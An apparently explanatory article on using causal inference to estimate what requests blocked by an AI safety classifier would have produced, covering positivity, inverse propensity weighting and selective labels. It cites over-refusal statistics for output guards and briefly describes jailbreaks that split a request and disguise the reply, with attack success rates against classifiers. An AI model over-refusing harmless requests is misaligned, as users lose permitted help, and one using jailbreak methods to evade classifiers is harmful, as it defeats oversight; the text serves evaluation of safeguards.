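# Estimating what refused requests would have produced: positivity and the evaluation of deterministic safety policies

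## The missing outcome and the positivity condition

Many language models run behind a safety classifier, a separate program that scores each request for risk and blocks those above a threshold. The classifier lets through some requests that lead to harmful answers and blocks others that the model would have answered harmlessly. Reviewers can count the harmful answers in the provider's records, but the blocked requests left no answers to review. Working out what they would have produced is a problem for causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened under a different action. The main obstacle is a condition called positivity. We can learn the results of an action from records only for cases in which the action had some chance of happening.

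Researchers developed this theory for medical treatments, advertisements, loans and bail hearings. Applying it to refusals is an inference, but a fairly safe one wherever the mathematics requires only a decision, a record and a missing outcome.

### One blocked request

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. The classifier scores the request at 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, so the user gets a refusal. The log holds the text, the score, the time and the decision. If the model had answered, it might have written the kind of warning that appears on a bleach bottle, or it might have written something a poisoner could use, but the log entry would be the same in both cases.

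Statisticians describe the situation with potential outcomes, one for each action the system could take. Y(answer) is the result if the system answers the request, and Y(refuse) is the result if it refuses. Let Y equal 1 when the user receives a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Y(refuse) is then 0 for every request, since a refusal delivers no answer, and only Y(answer) is uncertain. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same convention for lending, where the outcome of a denied loan has a fixed value and drops out of the analysis. Any loss the user suffers from a refusal is a separate outcome and needs its own variable. We can observe only one of the two potential outcomes for each request. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies for causal effects*, concluded from this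 that estimating causal effects is, in a sense, a missing data problem.

A policy is a rule that gives each request x a probability of being answered and a probability of being refused. The logging policy, π₀, is the policy that was in force when the log was recorded. The target policy, π, is the policy to be evaluated, for instance the same classifier with its threshold raised to 0.90. The propensity of a request is π₀(answer | x), the probability that the logging policy answers it. The question about cleaners has a propensity of zero, so its refusal is deterministic.

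Off-policy evaluation means estimating how the target policy would perform from data that a different policy generated. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the usual motive: live experiments can be costly or unethical and can harm the people in them. That motive applies with some force to a safety filter, since a live trial of a looser threshold may put harmful answers in users' hands. The quantity to estimate is the value of the target policy. With Y as above it is the share of all requests that would end in a harmful answer:

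V(π) = E[ π(answer | X) · Y(answer) ]

The log can supply this number for a stricter policy but not for a more lenient one. D'Amour recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to compare a predictive system with its loan officers. Where the system was stricter than the officers, the repayment records showed whether the borrower had defaulted. Where it was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment data. Thresholds work the same way. The log can show what a cut from 0.80 to 0.70 would have prevented, because the system answered every request between those scores. It can't show the effect of a rise to 0.90, because the system refused the requests between 0.80 and 0.90 and their outcomes were never recorded.

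### Three conditions for using the log

Estimating a policy's value from another policy's log rests on three standard conditions: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and positivity.

Consistency requires that when the system answered a request, the logged outcome is the potential outcome Y(answer) for that request, regardless of how the system reached its decision or what it decided about other requests. Douglas and colleagues consider this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot but doubtful for social platforms, where users affect one another. It can also fail in ordinary use of a system that refuses requests. A user may rephrase a refused question and get the answer a minute later, in which case the harm logged for the new wording depends on the decision about the old one. The provider may also change the underlying model during the logging period, so that "answer"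 covers two different treatments.

No unmeasured confounding means that, among requests with the same logged features, the decision to answer or refuse carries no further information about how harmful the answer would be. In symbols, with A for the action taken, (Y(answer), Y(refuse)) is independent of A given X. If human moderators make the decision and can see an account's history that isn't logged, they might allow a chemistry question from a teacher's account and block the same words from an account with a record of abuse. The answers given would then be less harmful than answers to the blocked copies would have been, and the log would not contain the information needed to correct for the difference. D'Amour describes the same problem with human decisions in general, which may rest on unrecorded "intangibles".

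A classifier that takes only the logged request as input cannot produce this kind of confounding. The closest existing analysis is by Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), who asked in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* how well a classifier that may decline to make a prediction would have scored had it not been allowed to decline. They prove that, given the input, the decision to abstain is independent of the score the hidden prediction would have earned, because the decision depends only on the input and perhaps an internal random draw, and neither gives access to the true label. They require that the evaluation data be separate from the training data, since otherwise the classifier may already have information about the correct labels. For refusals, the log must also store everything the classifier reads. If the classifier also reads earlier messages or an account flag, and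 the log keeps only the latest message, this independence is no longer guaranteed.

The question about cleaners violates positivity. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, call this condition full support. It requires that, for every context x and action a, the logging policy's probability π₀(a | x) be above zero whenever the target policy's probability π(a | x) is. A target policy with a threshold of 0.90 violates it by answering requests scoring 0.83, which the logging policy never answers. Strictly speaking, a stricter threshold of 0.70 violates it too, because it would refuse requests scoring 0.75, which the logging policy never refuses. This second violation doesn't prevent estimation, because Y(refuse) is known to be 0 for every request. The log only has to supply outcomes for the requests that the stricter policy would still answer, and the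 logging policy answered all of them.

If the logged text x completely determines the decision, neither hidden factors nor chance can influence it. This design therefore prevents confounding but also violates positivity. Independence holds trivially, because the action is constant given x, and a constant is independent of everything.

Propensity here is the probability that the rule lets a request be answered, not how often the request was answered in the data. Most long requests occur only once, so nearly every distinct text in a log has an observed answer rate of exactly zero or one, whatever rule the system used. Rosenbaum and Rubin noted the same about any covariate with many values. If the system refused a request on a coin toss, that request had a propensity of 0.5 and satisfies positivity. A model that writes its own refusals by random sampling may also answer the same request on another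 draw, in which case the propensity is small but above zero. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* (2026) notes that positivity is the only one of the three conditions that can be checked directly against the data. With a classifier the check can be even easier, because the threshold is recorded in the system's configuration.

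### Weighting by inverse propensity

When positivity holds, a simple estimator recovers the value of the target policy. It goes by the names of inverse propensity weighting and inverse propensity scoring, and for n logged requests it reads:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π₀(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) ] · Yᵢ

The estimator weights each logged result by π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), the probability that the target policy takes action a for request x divided by the probability that the logging policy does. The log contains action a for request x with probability π₀(a | x). Multiplying this probability by the weight cancels π₀(a | x), which must be above zero, and leaves π(a | x), so the estimate equals V(π) on average.

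In an invented example, the target policy answers all three requests. Its answers to requests 1 and 3 would be harmful and its answer to request 2 would not, so the true value is 2/3.

| Request | Y(answer) | Propensity under a coin toss | Weight if answered | Propensity with request 3 always refused | Weight if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
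| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | undefined |

The coin toss produces eight equally likely logs. In two of them the system answered both harmful requests, and the estimate is (2 + 2)/3 = 4/3. In four it answered exactly one, for an estimate of 2/3, and in the remaining two it answered neither, for an estimate of 0. A single log of three requests gives an unreliable estimate (4/3 is not a possible share), but the average over the eight logs is the correct share, 2/3, because each answered request counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar request that the coin toss led the system to refuse.

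Now suppose the classifier always refuses request 3. No log will contain an answer to it, so that answer's undefined weight never enters the calculation. The logged refusal has weight zero because the target policy never refuses. Only request 1 contributes to the estimate, which is 2/3 half the time and 0 otherwise. The estimate therefore averages 1/3, while the true value is 2/3. If the answer to request 3 had been harmless, the true value would have been 1/3, but the estimates would have been the same.

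Choe and colleagues give a larger example, also invented, in which a classifier faces 100 inputs. On 50 easy ones it always predicts and is always right. On 50 harder ones it would be right 80% of the time, but it abstains on 80% of them, so it makes 10 predictions and gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the inputs it answered is 58 out of 60, or about 97%. Weighting each hard prediction by 1/0.2 = 5 gives (50 + 8 × 5)/100 = 90%, which is what the classifier would score if it never abstained. If it abstained on all the hard inputs, there would be no hard predictions to weight, and this calculation could not recover the 90%.

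This failure can be nearly total in recommender systems. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with three items and so six possible rankings. The logging policy always shows the same ranking, which the target policy would choose with probability 0.1, so that ranking gets a weight of 0.1/1.0 = 0.1. The target policy gives the other five rankings a combined probability of 0.9, but their weights are undefined, and the estimator in effect treats their reward as zero.

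The meaning of that zero differs between fields. In advertising, a zero is a missed click, the worst result. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that when the lowest possible reward is zero, the plain estimator amounts to assuming the worst about untried actions. When Y stands for harm, zero is the best possible result, so the same estimator treats every blocked request as harmless. An analyst who ran it on a refusal log to assess a looser threshold of 0.90 would find that the change adds no harm, regardless of what the blocked requests contained.

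### From observational studies to logged decisions

Choe and colleagues cite Horvitz and Thompson's 1952 work for the weighting, and Rosenbaum and Rubin gave the condition its familiar form in 1983. Rosenbaum and Rubin were writing about non-randomized studies, in which patients who receive a treatment may differ systematically from those who do not. They defined the propensity score as the probability of treatment given a person's observed characteristics. They called treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" if it is independent of the two potential responses given those characteristics and if the probability of treatment is strictly between zero and one for everyone. They required both actions to be possible for everyone because they wanted the average difference between treatment and control over the whole population, but evaluating one particular target policy requires less than this.

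Computer scientists encountered the problem again in online advertising. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, studied contextual bandits, in which a system observes some context, picks an action and learns the reward of that action alone. They wrote that evaluation is "hopeless" if the logging policy always picks action 1 and the policy under evaluation always picks action 2. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, studied advertising logs in which the probability of the chosen action is unknown and "may in fact always be 1". To handle this, they treated changes of policy over time as if they were randomization, which requires that the policy did change for the contexts in question.

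Tanaka and colleagues report that large industrial systems often use deterministic logging because choosing randomly among many items is inefficient and risky. In real-time advertising auctions, according to *Breaking Determinism* (2025), the highest bidder wins with probability one, so no other advertisement can appear. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem in rankings by using the randomness of users' behavior instead of the system's. Even in a fixed ranking, a reader may scroll down and click the third item, so the log includes some results for low-ranked items. Nothing comparable seems available for a refusal, because the user never sees the withheld answer.

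Outside computing, the same gap is often called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) applies the term to data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes are observed. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them. A lender learns about default only from the loans it made, and a bank that blocks a card payment does not find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

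Judges and loan officers act on impressions that no file contains, so confounding is a large part of the difficulty in those cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues built their method around differences between judges. When a single classifier with a fixed threshold decides which requests to refuse, there are no unrecorded impressions, but there are also no differences between decision-makers to use. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels even when there are no unobserved factors.

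### Why more logs of the same kind do not help

Making the log a hundred times longer reduces the random error in the estimated harm of answered requests to about a tenth, but it doesn't reduce the error from a positivity failure. Sachdeva and colleagues stress that this error is bias and not variance, and that it persists with unlimited data. Its size depends on how much harm the never-answered requests would have caused.

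Langford and colleagues prove the point with two imaginary worlds. The context x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logging policy takes action 0 when x is 0 and action 1 when x is 1, and the policy under evaluation takes the other action in each case.

| Context | Logged action | Reward logged in both worlds | Reward of the other action, world D | Reward of the other action, world D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
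| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The policy under evaluation is worth 0 in world D and 1 in world D′, the widest gap possible. Yet the two worlds generate logs with the same distribution, so no procedure can tell them apart from the log alone. The logging policy uses each action half the time, but data on an action doesn't help if none of it comes from the contexts in question. Similarly, a provider whose system answers 99% of its traffic may still know nothing about the answers it withholds from the other 1%.

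Epidemiologists distinguish gaps in data that arise by chance from gaps that follow from a rule or a fact of nature. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains that in a chance gap, a combination is possible but happens to be rare or absent in the sample. A larger sample would tend to fill it. The paper's example of a gap that no sample can fill is a person born without a uterus, who cannot undergo a hysterectomy and for whom the effect of one is undefined. A refused request is different because the model could have answered it, so Y(answer) is meaningful. A treatment guideline is a closer parallel. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, notes that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are by rule ineligible for clot-dissolving therapy. A registry kept under that guideline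 will contain no data on how such patients would have fared with the drug, however many years it runs.

An estimate made without positivity can still be correct. Choe and colleagues compared two image classifiers that shared one underlying model and differed only in when they abstained, one below a confidence of 0.8 and the other below 0.5. Both rules were deterministic, so positivity failed. The true difference between the hidden models was zero, and the 95% confidence interval, from −0.005 to 0.018, contained it. The researchers attributed this to the circumstances of the comparison. The stricter classifier abstained on everything that the other one did, and the hidden scores on the abstentions happened to be similar, at 0.604 and 0.576. They could establish this because they had the underlying model and could look up the withheld predictions. An evaluator with only the log would have computed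 the same interval but could not have known whether to trust it.

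## Deciding which counterfactual to estimate

"What the refused request would have produced" can mean the wording of the missing answer, a judgement on that wording, or an event that follows from it. It also depends on which system would have written the answer. These choices define the quantity being estimated, so more data cannot settle them. The estimated number of harms a classifier prevented can differ by a factor of ten or more depending on which choices the evaluator makes.

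### Text, harmfulness and consequences

The most basic outcome is the text of the answer. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. Strictly, the missing outcome is a probability distribution over possible answers.

The outcome Y in the formulas above is harmfulness, which is a judgement on the text under a written policy. It depends heavily on the policy's severity threshold. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports human labels for 1,250 answers from gpt-4 and gpt-5.1, covering sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. The annotators rated 95 answers low in severity, 39 medium and 7 high, and the rest safe. The set therefore contains 141 harmful answers if the threshold is "low", 46 if it is "medium", and 7 if it is "high".

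Some policies define harm by comparison with a second system's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, test Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Language models generate a list of criteria for each target question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts as harmful if its score on those criteria is at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards.

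Consequences are what happens after someone reads the answer. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a description of GPT-5's safety training, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building explosives, so the same text could be harmless or harmful. An answer can also break the policy and be of little use to anyone, because instructions extracted with some jailbreaks may well be wrong. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguise the reply, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

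If the outcome is a consequence of the answer, Y(refuse) is also no longer known to be 0. For example, if Y means "someone was poisoned", a refused user may still find the recipe elsewhere. Both potential outcomes are then missing for a refused request. They are usually missing for an answered one too, since providers seldom learn what a user did next. The calculations below use the harmfulness of the text as the outcome, so they count harmful answers and not injuries.

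### Which system would have answered

The right comparison for deciding whether the classifier is worth having is the same model with the classifier turned off. That model may still refuse, because developers train most chat models to decline some requests. This comparison corresponds to what Choe and colleagues call the counterfactual score, which they estimated for abstaining classifiers. Comparing with a model without refusal training instead shows what all the safeguards together hold back. A new threshold or a new classifier is a third comparison, in which the system may still refuse many of the same requests.

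The question about household cleaners, which scored 0.83, shows how far these can diverge. The outcomes in this table are invented.

| Alternative system | What the user would receive | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, classifier off | A warning about which products not to mix | 0 |
| Model without refusal training, classifier off | Directions for producing the gas on purpose | 1 |
| Same model, threshold raised to 0.90 | The same warning, since 0.83 is below 0.90 | 0 |
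| Same model, threshold raised to 0.82 | A refusal | 0 |

This refusal prevented nothing and deprived the user of a useful warning, compared with the model with its classifier off, but it is also true that the safeguards prevented a harmful answer, compared with the model without refusal training. Either the classifier or the refusal training would have been enough alone in this example, so an evaluator who removes one at a time will find that neither prevented anything.

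Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no classifier and 4.4% of the time with the company's first generation of classifiers. Out of 100 such attempts, about 96 fail when the classifier is on, but 14 of those would have failed anyway because of the model's own behaviour, so the classifier accounts for about 82.

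The choice of model also matters. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares how two OpenAI models responded to a request for the currents, battery type and wiring of a fireworks firing circuit. The older model, o3, supplied the figures, while GPT-5 declined to give them and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. The two models differ in many ways, but the paper also reports controlled experiments comparing an older and a newer kind of safety training. The newer kind made answers notably safer on some types of request, including dual-use questions about illicit activity.

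A substitute model is a poor guide to what the original would have written. In the 42,000 prompt-response pairs covered by *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the rate of harmful responses varied by model family and by model. The rate did not vary consistently with model size, and in the Gemma family the largest model had the highest rate. Hu and colleagues gave the same 600 public prompts to six models. Based on labels from an automated grader, the share of responses more severe than the prompt ranged from 3.5% to 9.7% across the models.

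All of these comparisons keep the logged requests fixed. If a provider announced that it had turned its classifier off, people would probably send different requests, and a log recorded under the old policy contains none of them.

### What each kind of refusal leaves in the log

How much of the outcome is missing depends on where in the process the refusal happened. The account below is based on current developer documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, which describe what a customer's software receives.

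| Cause of the refusal | What the customer's log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks the request before any output | The request, a refusal code, often a policy category | The whole answer |
| Classifier stops an answer while it is streaming | The text up to that point | The rest of the answer |
| Provider withholds the stream and a check fails | The request, but no text | The whole answer |
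| The model declines in its own words | The refusal text | Nothing, if the comparison is the same model with the classifier off |
| A fallback model takes over | The fallback model's answer | The first model's answer |

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* shows a refusal before any output as a successful response with empty content, zero output tokens and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The "frontier_llm" category covers requests that could help to develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. An evaluator counting the dangerous answers that the classifier prevented should separate those refusals from the others.

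Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives an example in which a classifier intervenes during streaming and the response keeps the few words already sent. It lists refusals by the model itself as standard text responses. These carry no refusal code, so finding them requires reading or classifying the text. In a classifier evaluation they are observed outcomes with Y = 0, because the classifier let the request through and the model declined.

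According to OpenAI's page on safety checks, the company may delay streaming for a user who is potentially violating its policies while it runs an additional check on the output. If the output fails that check, no tokens appear, so the customer's log looks the same as if the system had blocked the request on arrival. OpenAI can also block a user's identifier, after which every request from that identifier to GPT-5 returns an error, regardless of its content. Those refusals depend on the user's history, so an analyst would need that history in the log to avoid the confounding described earlier.

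A provider may have records of withheld answers that its customers never see. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests a guard for models that take images and text, placing it either before or after generation. If the guard refuses a request before generation, it returns a fixed message and no answer exists. In the other position, it judges a saved candidate answer. The user gets the same fixed message after a refusal, but a reviewer can read the withheld text. A provider with this second design is missing the outcome only if it doesn't keep the candidates.

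Some guards allow outcomes between a full refusal and the model's original answer. *SentGuard* (2026) describes one that checks an answer as it streams. Depending on its verdict, the system can stop the answer, replace the rest with a refusal, or restrict the rest to general safety information. In the last case, the log contains a complete answer, but not the one the model had begun to write. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier reads the prompt alone and then the growing answer in batches, so it can produce both empty records and partial ones.

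Fallback models complicate the record further. In Anthropic's system, a customer can have a refused request sent automatically to another Claude model. The response identifies the model that answered and marks the point where it took over. If the refusal came in the middle of a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the logged answer contains text from both models. Without streaming, the response omits the first model's partial text and keeps only its token count. For roughly the next hour, further requests in that conversation may go directly to the fallback model. These turns have no refusal in the record, so a simple count of refusals will miss them.

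Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, and a flagged request may go to a less capable fallback model. The missing outcome is what the more capable model would have written, so the fallback answer should not be used in its place. A harmless reply from the fallback model shows how this arrangement performed on the request, but the more capable model might still have written something dangerous.

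### Harmful requests and harmful answers

After any kind of refusal, reviewers can still read the request and label whether it was harmful. The label describes what the user asked for, which the model might not have supplied, so the share of blocked requests labeled harmful may differ from the share of refusals that prevented harm.

A request and its response can differ in harmfulness in either direction. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for model responses, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but a response that refuses, or that explains how fire investigators work, can be safe. An innocuous request can also get a harmful response if the model provides more than was asked for. *WildGuard* (2024), an earlier set of moderation tools, used separate test data for harmful prompts and harmful responses. One of its response tests included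 only prompts that had received both safe and unsafe responses, so a label on the prompt could not classify all those responses correctly.

Hu and colleagues measured the gap under conditions close to the classifier-off comparison. They sent prompts written by trained annotators to the two models with content filtering disabled, and had people label each prompt and each response independently. Of the harmful prompts, 89.3% received a response less severe than the prompt. Using prompt harmfulness to predict response harmfulness gave a precision of 12.8%, so about one harmful prompt in eight led to a harmful response. Recall was 77.3%, with 109 of the 141 harmful responses coming from harmful prompts. The other 32 came from prompts labelled entirely safe and were mostly of low severity.

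*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* shows a similar gap on a larger scale. In its corpus, 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, while the worst model family averaged 5.55% harmful responses.

These rates don't apply to the requests a deployed classifier blocks. Hu and colleagues designed their prompts to cover every category and severity level, and they state that the prompts do not represent natural traffic. Blocked traffic may include many skilled jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that 86% of attacks on an unguarded model succeeded, nearly seven times the rate for harmful prompts in Hu and colleagues' corpus. The ratio is only a rough guide because the sources define harm differently, but it suggests that the share of harmful requests that would get a harmful answer could fall anywhere in a wide range.

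Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that guards refuse too much because they assess the input without considering whether the model would have responded safely. Their guard, OutGuard, reads the model's internal activations during generation and predicts whether the output will be unsafe. For training, they grouped harmful inputs by whether the model refused, gave a cautionary reply or produced harmful content, and counted only the harmful content as unsafe.

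One of their comparisons shows the effect of the labels. An existing guard, LoD, missed 0.3% of harmful outputs and blocked 62.5% of harmless ones when protecting LLaVA 1.6. Li and Zhan then retrained its classifier on their own training set, with labels based on the outputs. The retrained version blocked 11.2% of harmless outputs but missed 9.5% of harmful ones. OutGuard did better on both counts, at 7.5% and 5.5%. On prompts that only look harmful, though, OutGuard's over-refusal rate was still 58% with LLaVA and 63% with a second model, Qwen 3.5.

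Li and Zhan could calculate these error rates because they had the models' responses and could label them. When a guard stops an answer early in deployment, the log contains its prediction of harm but not the full answer needed to check that prediction.

### The running case

The calculations from here on use an invented case. A provider receives 1,000,000 requests. A classifier scores each one from 0 to 1 before the model writes anything, and the system refuses every request that scores 0.8 or more. It refuses 10,000 requests, whose scores are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, and answers the other 990,000. Of those answers, 500 are harmful. The harm share, the fraction of requests whose answers are harmful, is 20% among requests scoring just below 0.8.

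Let H be the unknown number of refused requests that would have received harmful answers under the alternative system. That system is the same model with the classifier off, and it gives each request one answer, which may be a refusal.

We assume for now that the labels on answers are perfect, though in practice they are not. In Hu and colleagues' tests, an automated grader based on GPT-5 found 92% of the prompts labeled harmful but only 48% of the responses labeled harmful, and 77% of the harmful labels it gave to responses were wrong.

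| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | H | 10,000 − H | 10,000 |
| Answered | 500 | 989,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | H + 500 | 999,500 − H | 1,000,000 |

Four common measures follow from the table:

- Precision is the share of refusals that prevented a harmful answer: H / 10,000.
- Recall is the share of all potential harmful answers that the classifier prevented: H / (H + 500).
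- The false-positive rate is the share of requests with harmless answers that the system refused: (10,000 − H) / (999,500 − H).
- The harm rate with the classifier off is the share of all requests that would end in a harmful answer: (500 + H) / 1,000,000.

All four contain H, but the harm share among answered requests is 500 / 990,000, or about 0.05%, whatever the refused requests would have produced.

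| H | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Harm rate, classifier off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 5% | 50% | 0.95% | 0.10% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 80% | 0.80% | 0.25% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 90.9% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95.2% | 0% | 1.05% |

Every row is compatible with the same log. We would get the row for 2,000 if the 20% harm share just below the threshold also held for everything above it, which we can't confirm from the log. Recall changes fastest when H is small. It rises by 50 percentage points as H goes from 0 to 500, but by only about four as H goes from 5,000 to 10,000. A provider that is confident H runs into the thousands can therefore say that recall is high without knowing H precisely, but precision would still be very uncertain.

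The false-positive rate looks better determined, because it can't exceed about 1%. That ceiling is almost the same as the refusal rate (10,000 in 1,000,000), and it is easy to confuse the false-positive rate with the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifier flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic, and define this as the proportion of queries refused. Anthropic's summary of the same work calls the figure a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the flagged queries were harmless. In the running case, treating the refusal rate as the false-positive rate sets H to about zero, which would mean the classifier prevented almost nothing.

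Labelling the refused requests would not determine H either. Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 and find 6,000 of them harmful, so that precision appears to be 60%. If those 6,000 led to harmful answers as often as the harmful prompts in Hu and colleagues' corpus did, they would add 768 to H, and precision would be about 8%. At the 86% rate of Anthropic's jailbreak attempts, they would add 5,160, and precision would be about 52%. Neither figure counts any harmful answers to the 4,000 requests that looked harmless.

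A provider considering a threshold of 0.90 needs to estimate only the part of H that comes from requests the change would release. With scores spread evenly, the change would release 5,000 of the refused requests and add between 0 and 5,000 harmful answers. Even an exact value for H would not generally determine how many it would add. If H were 2,000, for example, all 2,000 harmful answers might come from requests scoring above 0.90, and the new threshold would add none.

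## Checking which questions the logs can answer

An evaluator can tell whether a log supports a question without knowing any of the missing outcomes. The check needs only the logged requests, the rule that answered or refused them, and the target policy. It has four steps:

1. Write the refusal rule as a propensity for each request. In the running case, π₀(answer | x) is 1 if the request scored below 0.8 and 0 otherwise.
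2. Apply the target policy to every logged request, including the refused ones, to get π(answer | x).
3. Mark each request that the target policy might answer and the logging policy always refused.
4. Add up π(answer | x) over the marked requests and divide by the number of requests in the log.

If the target policy is also a fixed threshold, the result is the marked share of traffic. Raising the threshold to 0.90 marks 5,000 of the 1,000,000 requests, or 0.5%. Turning the classifier off marks all 10,000 refused requests, or 1%.

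Step 1 has to cover everything that can stop an answer. Requests from a blocked account have a propensity of zero, even if their scores are low. Step 1 must also use the scores the classifier gave at the time. A retrained classifier might give 0.75 to a request that its predecessor scored at 0.83 and refused, and an evaluator using the new score would wrongly conclude that the log contains an answer.

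Two classifiers can refuse the same number of requests but not the same requests, so comparing refusal rates is no substitute for this check. Suppose a new classifier also refuses 10,000 requests, but the old one let 3,000 of them through. The new one must then let through 3,000 requests that the old one refused, or 0.3% of traffic. We can use the log to count the harmful answers that the new refusals would prevent, but not the ones that the new classifier would add, because the log has no answers to requests that the old one refused.

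### The size of the bias

Sachdeva and colleagues define a quantity called support divergence, which is close to the result of step 4. Let U(x) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes for request x. The support divergence is the average probability that the target policy gives to those actions:

D(π | π₀) = E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(X)} π(a | X) ]

This sum includes refusals that the logging policy would never have made. Step 4 leaves them out because their outcome is known to be 0.

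Unsupported actions bias the inverse propensity estimate, and a short derivation gives the amount. Write δ(x, a) for the average outcome of action a on request x. For supported actions the propensities cancel, as before, and unsupported actions never appear in the log, so the estimate averages

E[V̂(π)] = E[ Σ_{a ∉ U(X)} π(a | X) · δ(X, a) ]

The true value V(π) is the same sum taken over all actions. Subtracting it leaves

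bias = E[V̂(π)] − V(π) = −E[ Σ_{a ∈ U(X)} π(a | X) · δ(X, a) ]

The bias is therefore minus the expected reward on the unsupported actions, and it doesn't depend on the number of logged requests. For a refusal log, δ(x, answer) is the probability that the answer would be harmful, so with the classifier off the bias is −H / 1,000,000.

In the running case, the estimator gives each of the 990,000 answers a weight of 1. Since 500 of them are harmful, it estimates a harm rate of 0.05% with the classifier off. If H is 6,000, the true rate is 6,500 / 1,000,000, or 0.65%, which is 13 times the estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.046% to 0.054% and would not reflect this error.

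Refused requests count as harmless in this estimator only because harm is coded as 1. If an analyst instead codes safe outcomes as 1 and harmful ones as 0, the log's 989,500 safe answers give an estimated safe share of 98.95%, and therefore a harm rate of 1.05%. This is equivalent to assuming that every refused request would have received a harmful answer. Applied to the same log, the two codings give the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, where H is 0 and 10,000.

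Sachdeva and colleagues saw the practical effect of this when they trained decision policies with the estimator. Shifting all rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] doesn't change which action is best, but it made policies trained with plain inverse weighting much worse.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of requests. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) uses it to reduce variance. Here it gives 500 / 990,000, or 0.0505%, under either coding. That agreement doesn't make the estimate trustworthy, because the variant in effect assumes that refused requests are exactly as dangerous as answered ones. H would then be about 5, although one in five requests just below the threshold received a harmful answer.

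### Stricter and looser thresholds

Suppose that 2,000 of the answered requests scored between 0.70 and 0.80, and that 300 of them received harmful answers. We can then calculate the effect of a threshold of 0.70 from the log. Harmful answers would fall from 500 to 200, and users would lose 1,700 harmless ones. The effect of each looser policy in the table depends on answers to refused requests, which the log does not contain.

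| Target policy | Refused requests it would answer | Share of all requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.70 | 0 | 0% | 200 |
| Threshold 0.80 (unchanged) | 0 | 0% | 500 |
| Threshold 0.82 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 plus an unknown number |
| Threshold 0.90 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 500 plus an unknown number |
| Classifier off | 10,000 | 1% | 500 + H |

The asymmetry depends on counting a refusal as zero harm. If the provider also wants to know how many users would cancel their subscriptions after a refusal, it can't use the log to evaluate the stricter threshold either. The system never refused requests that scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and the users who sent them may react differently from users whose requests scored 0.95.

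An evaluator who has logged propensities but no access to the classifier can estimate the support divergence from the weights. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the average weight in the log and the support divergence add up to 1 in expectation. With the classifier off, the 990,000 answers have weight 1 and the 10,000 refusals have weight 0, so the average weight is 0.99 and the divergence is 0.01. For the threshold of 0.90, the average weight is 0.995 and the divergence is 0.005.

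This shortcut also flags the stricter threshold, even though every outcome needed to evaluate it is available. The 2,000 answers that the threshold would turn into refusals get zero weight, so the average weight is 0.998. Counting unsupported answers directly is better when the classifier is deterministic. The shortcut can also be noisy when the classifier is randomized, because an answered request with a propensity of 0.001 can contribute a weight of 1,000.

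### Forbidden answers and rare answers

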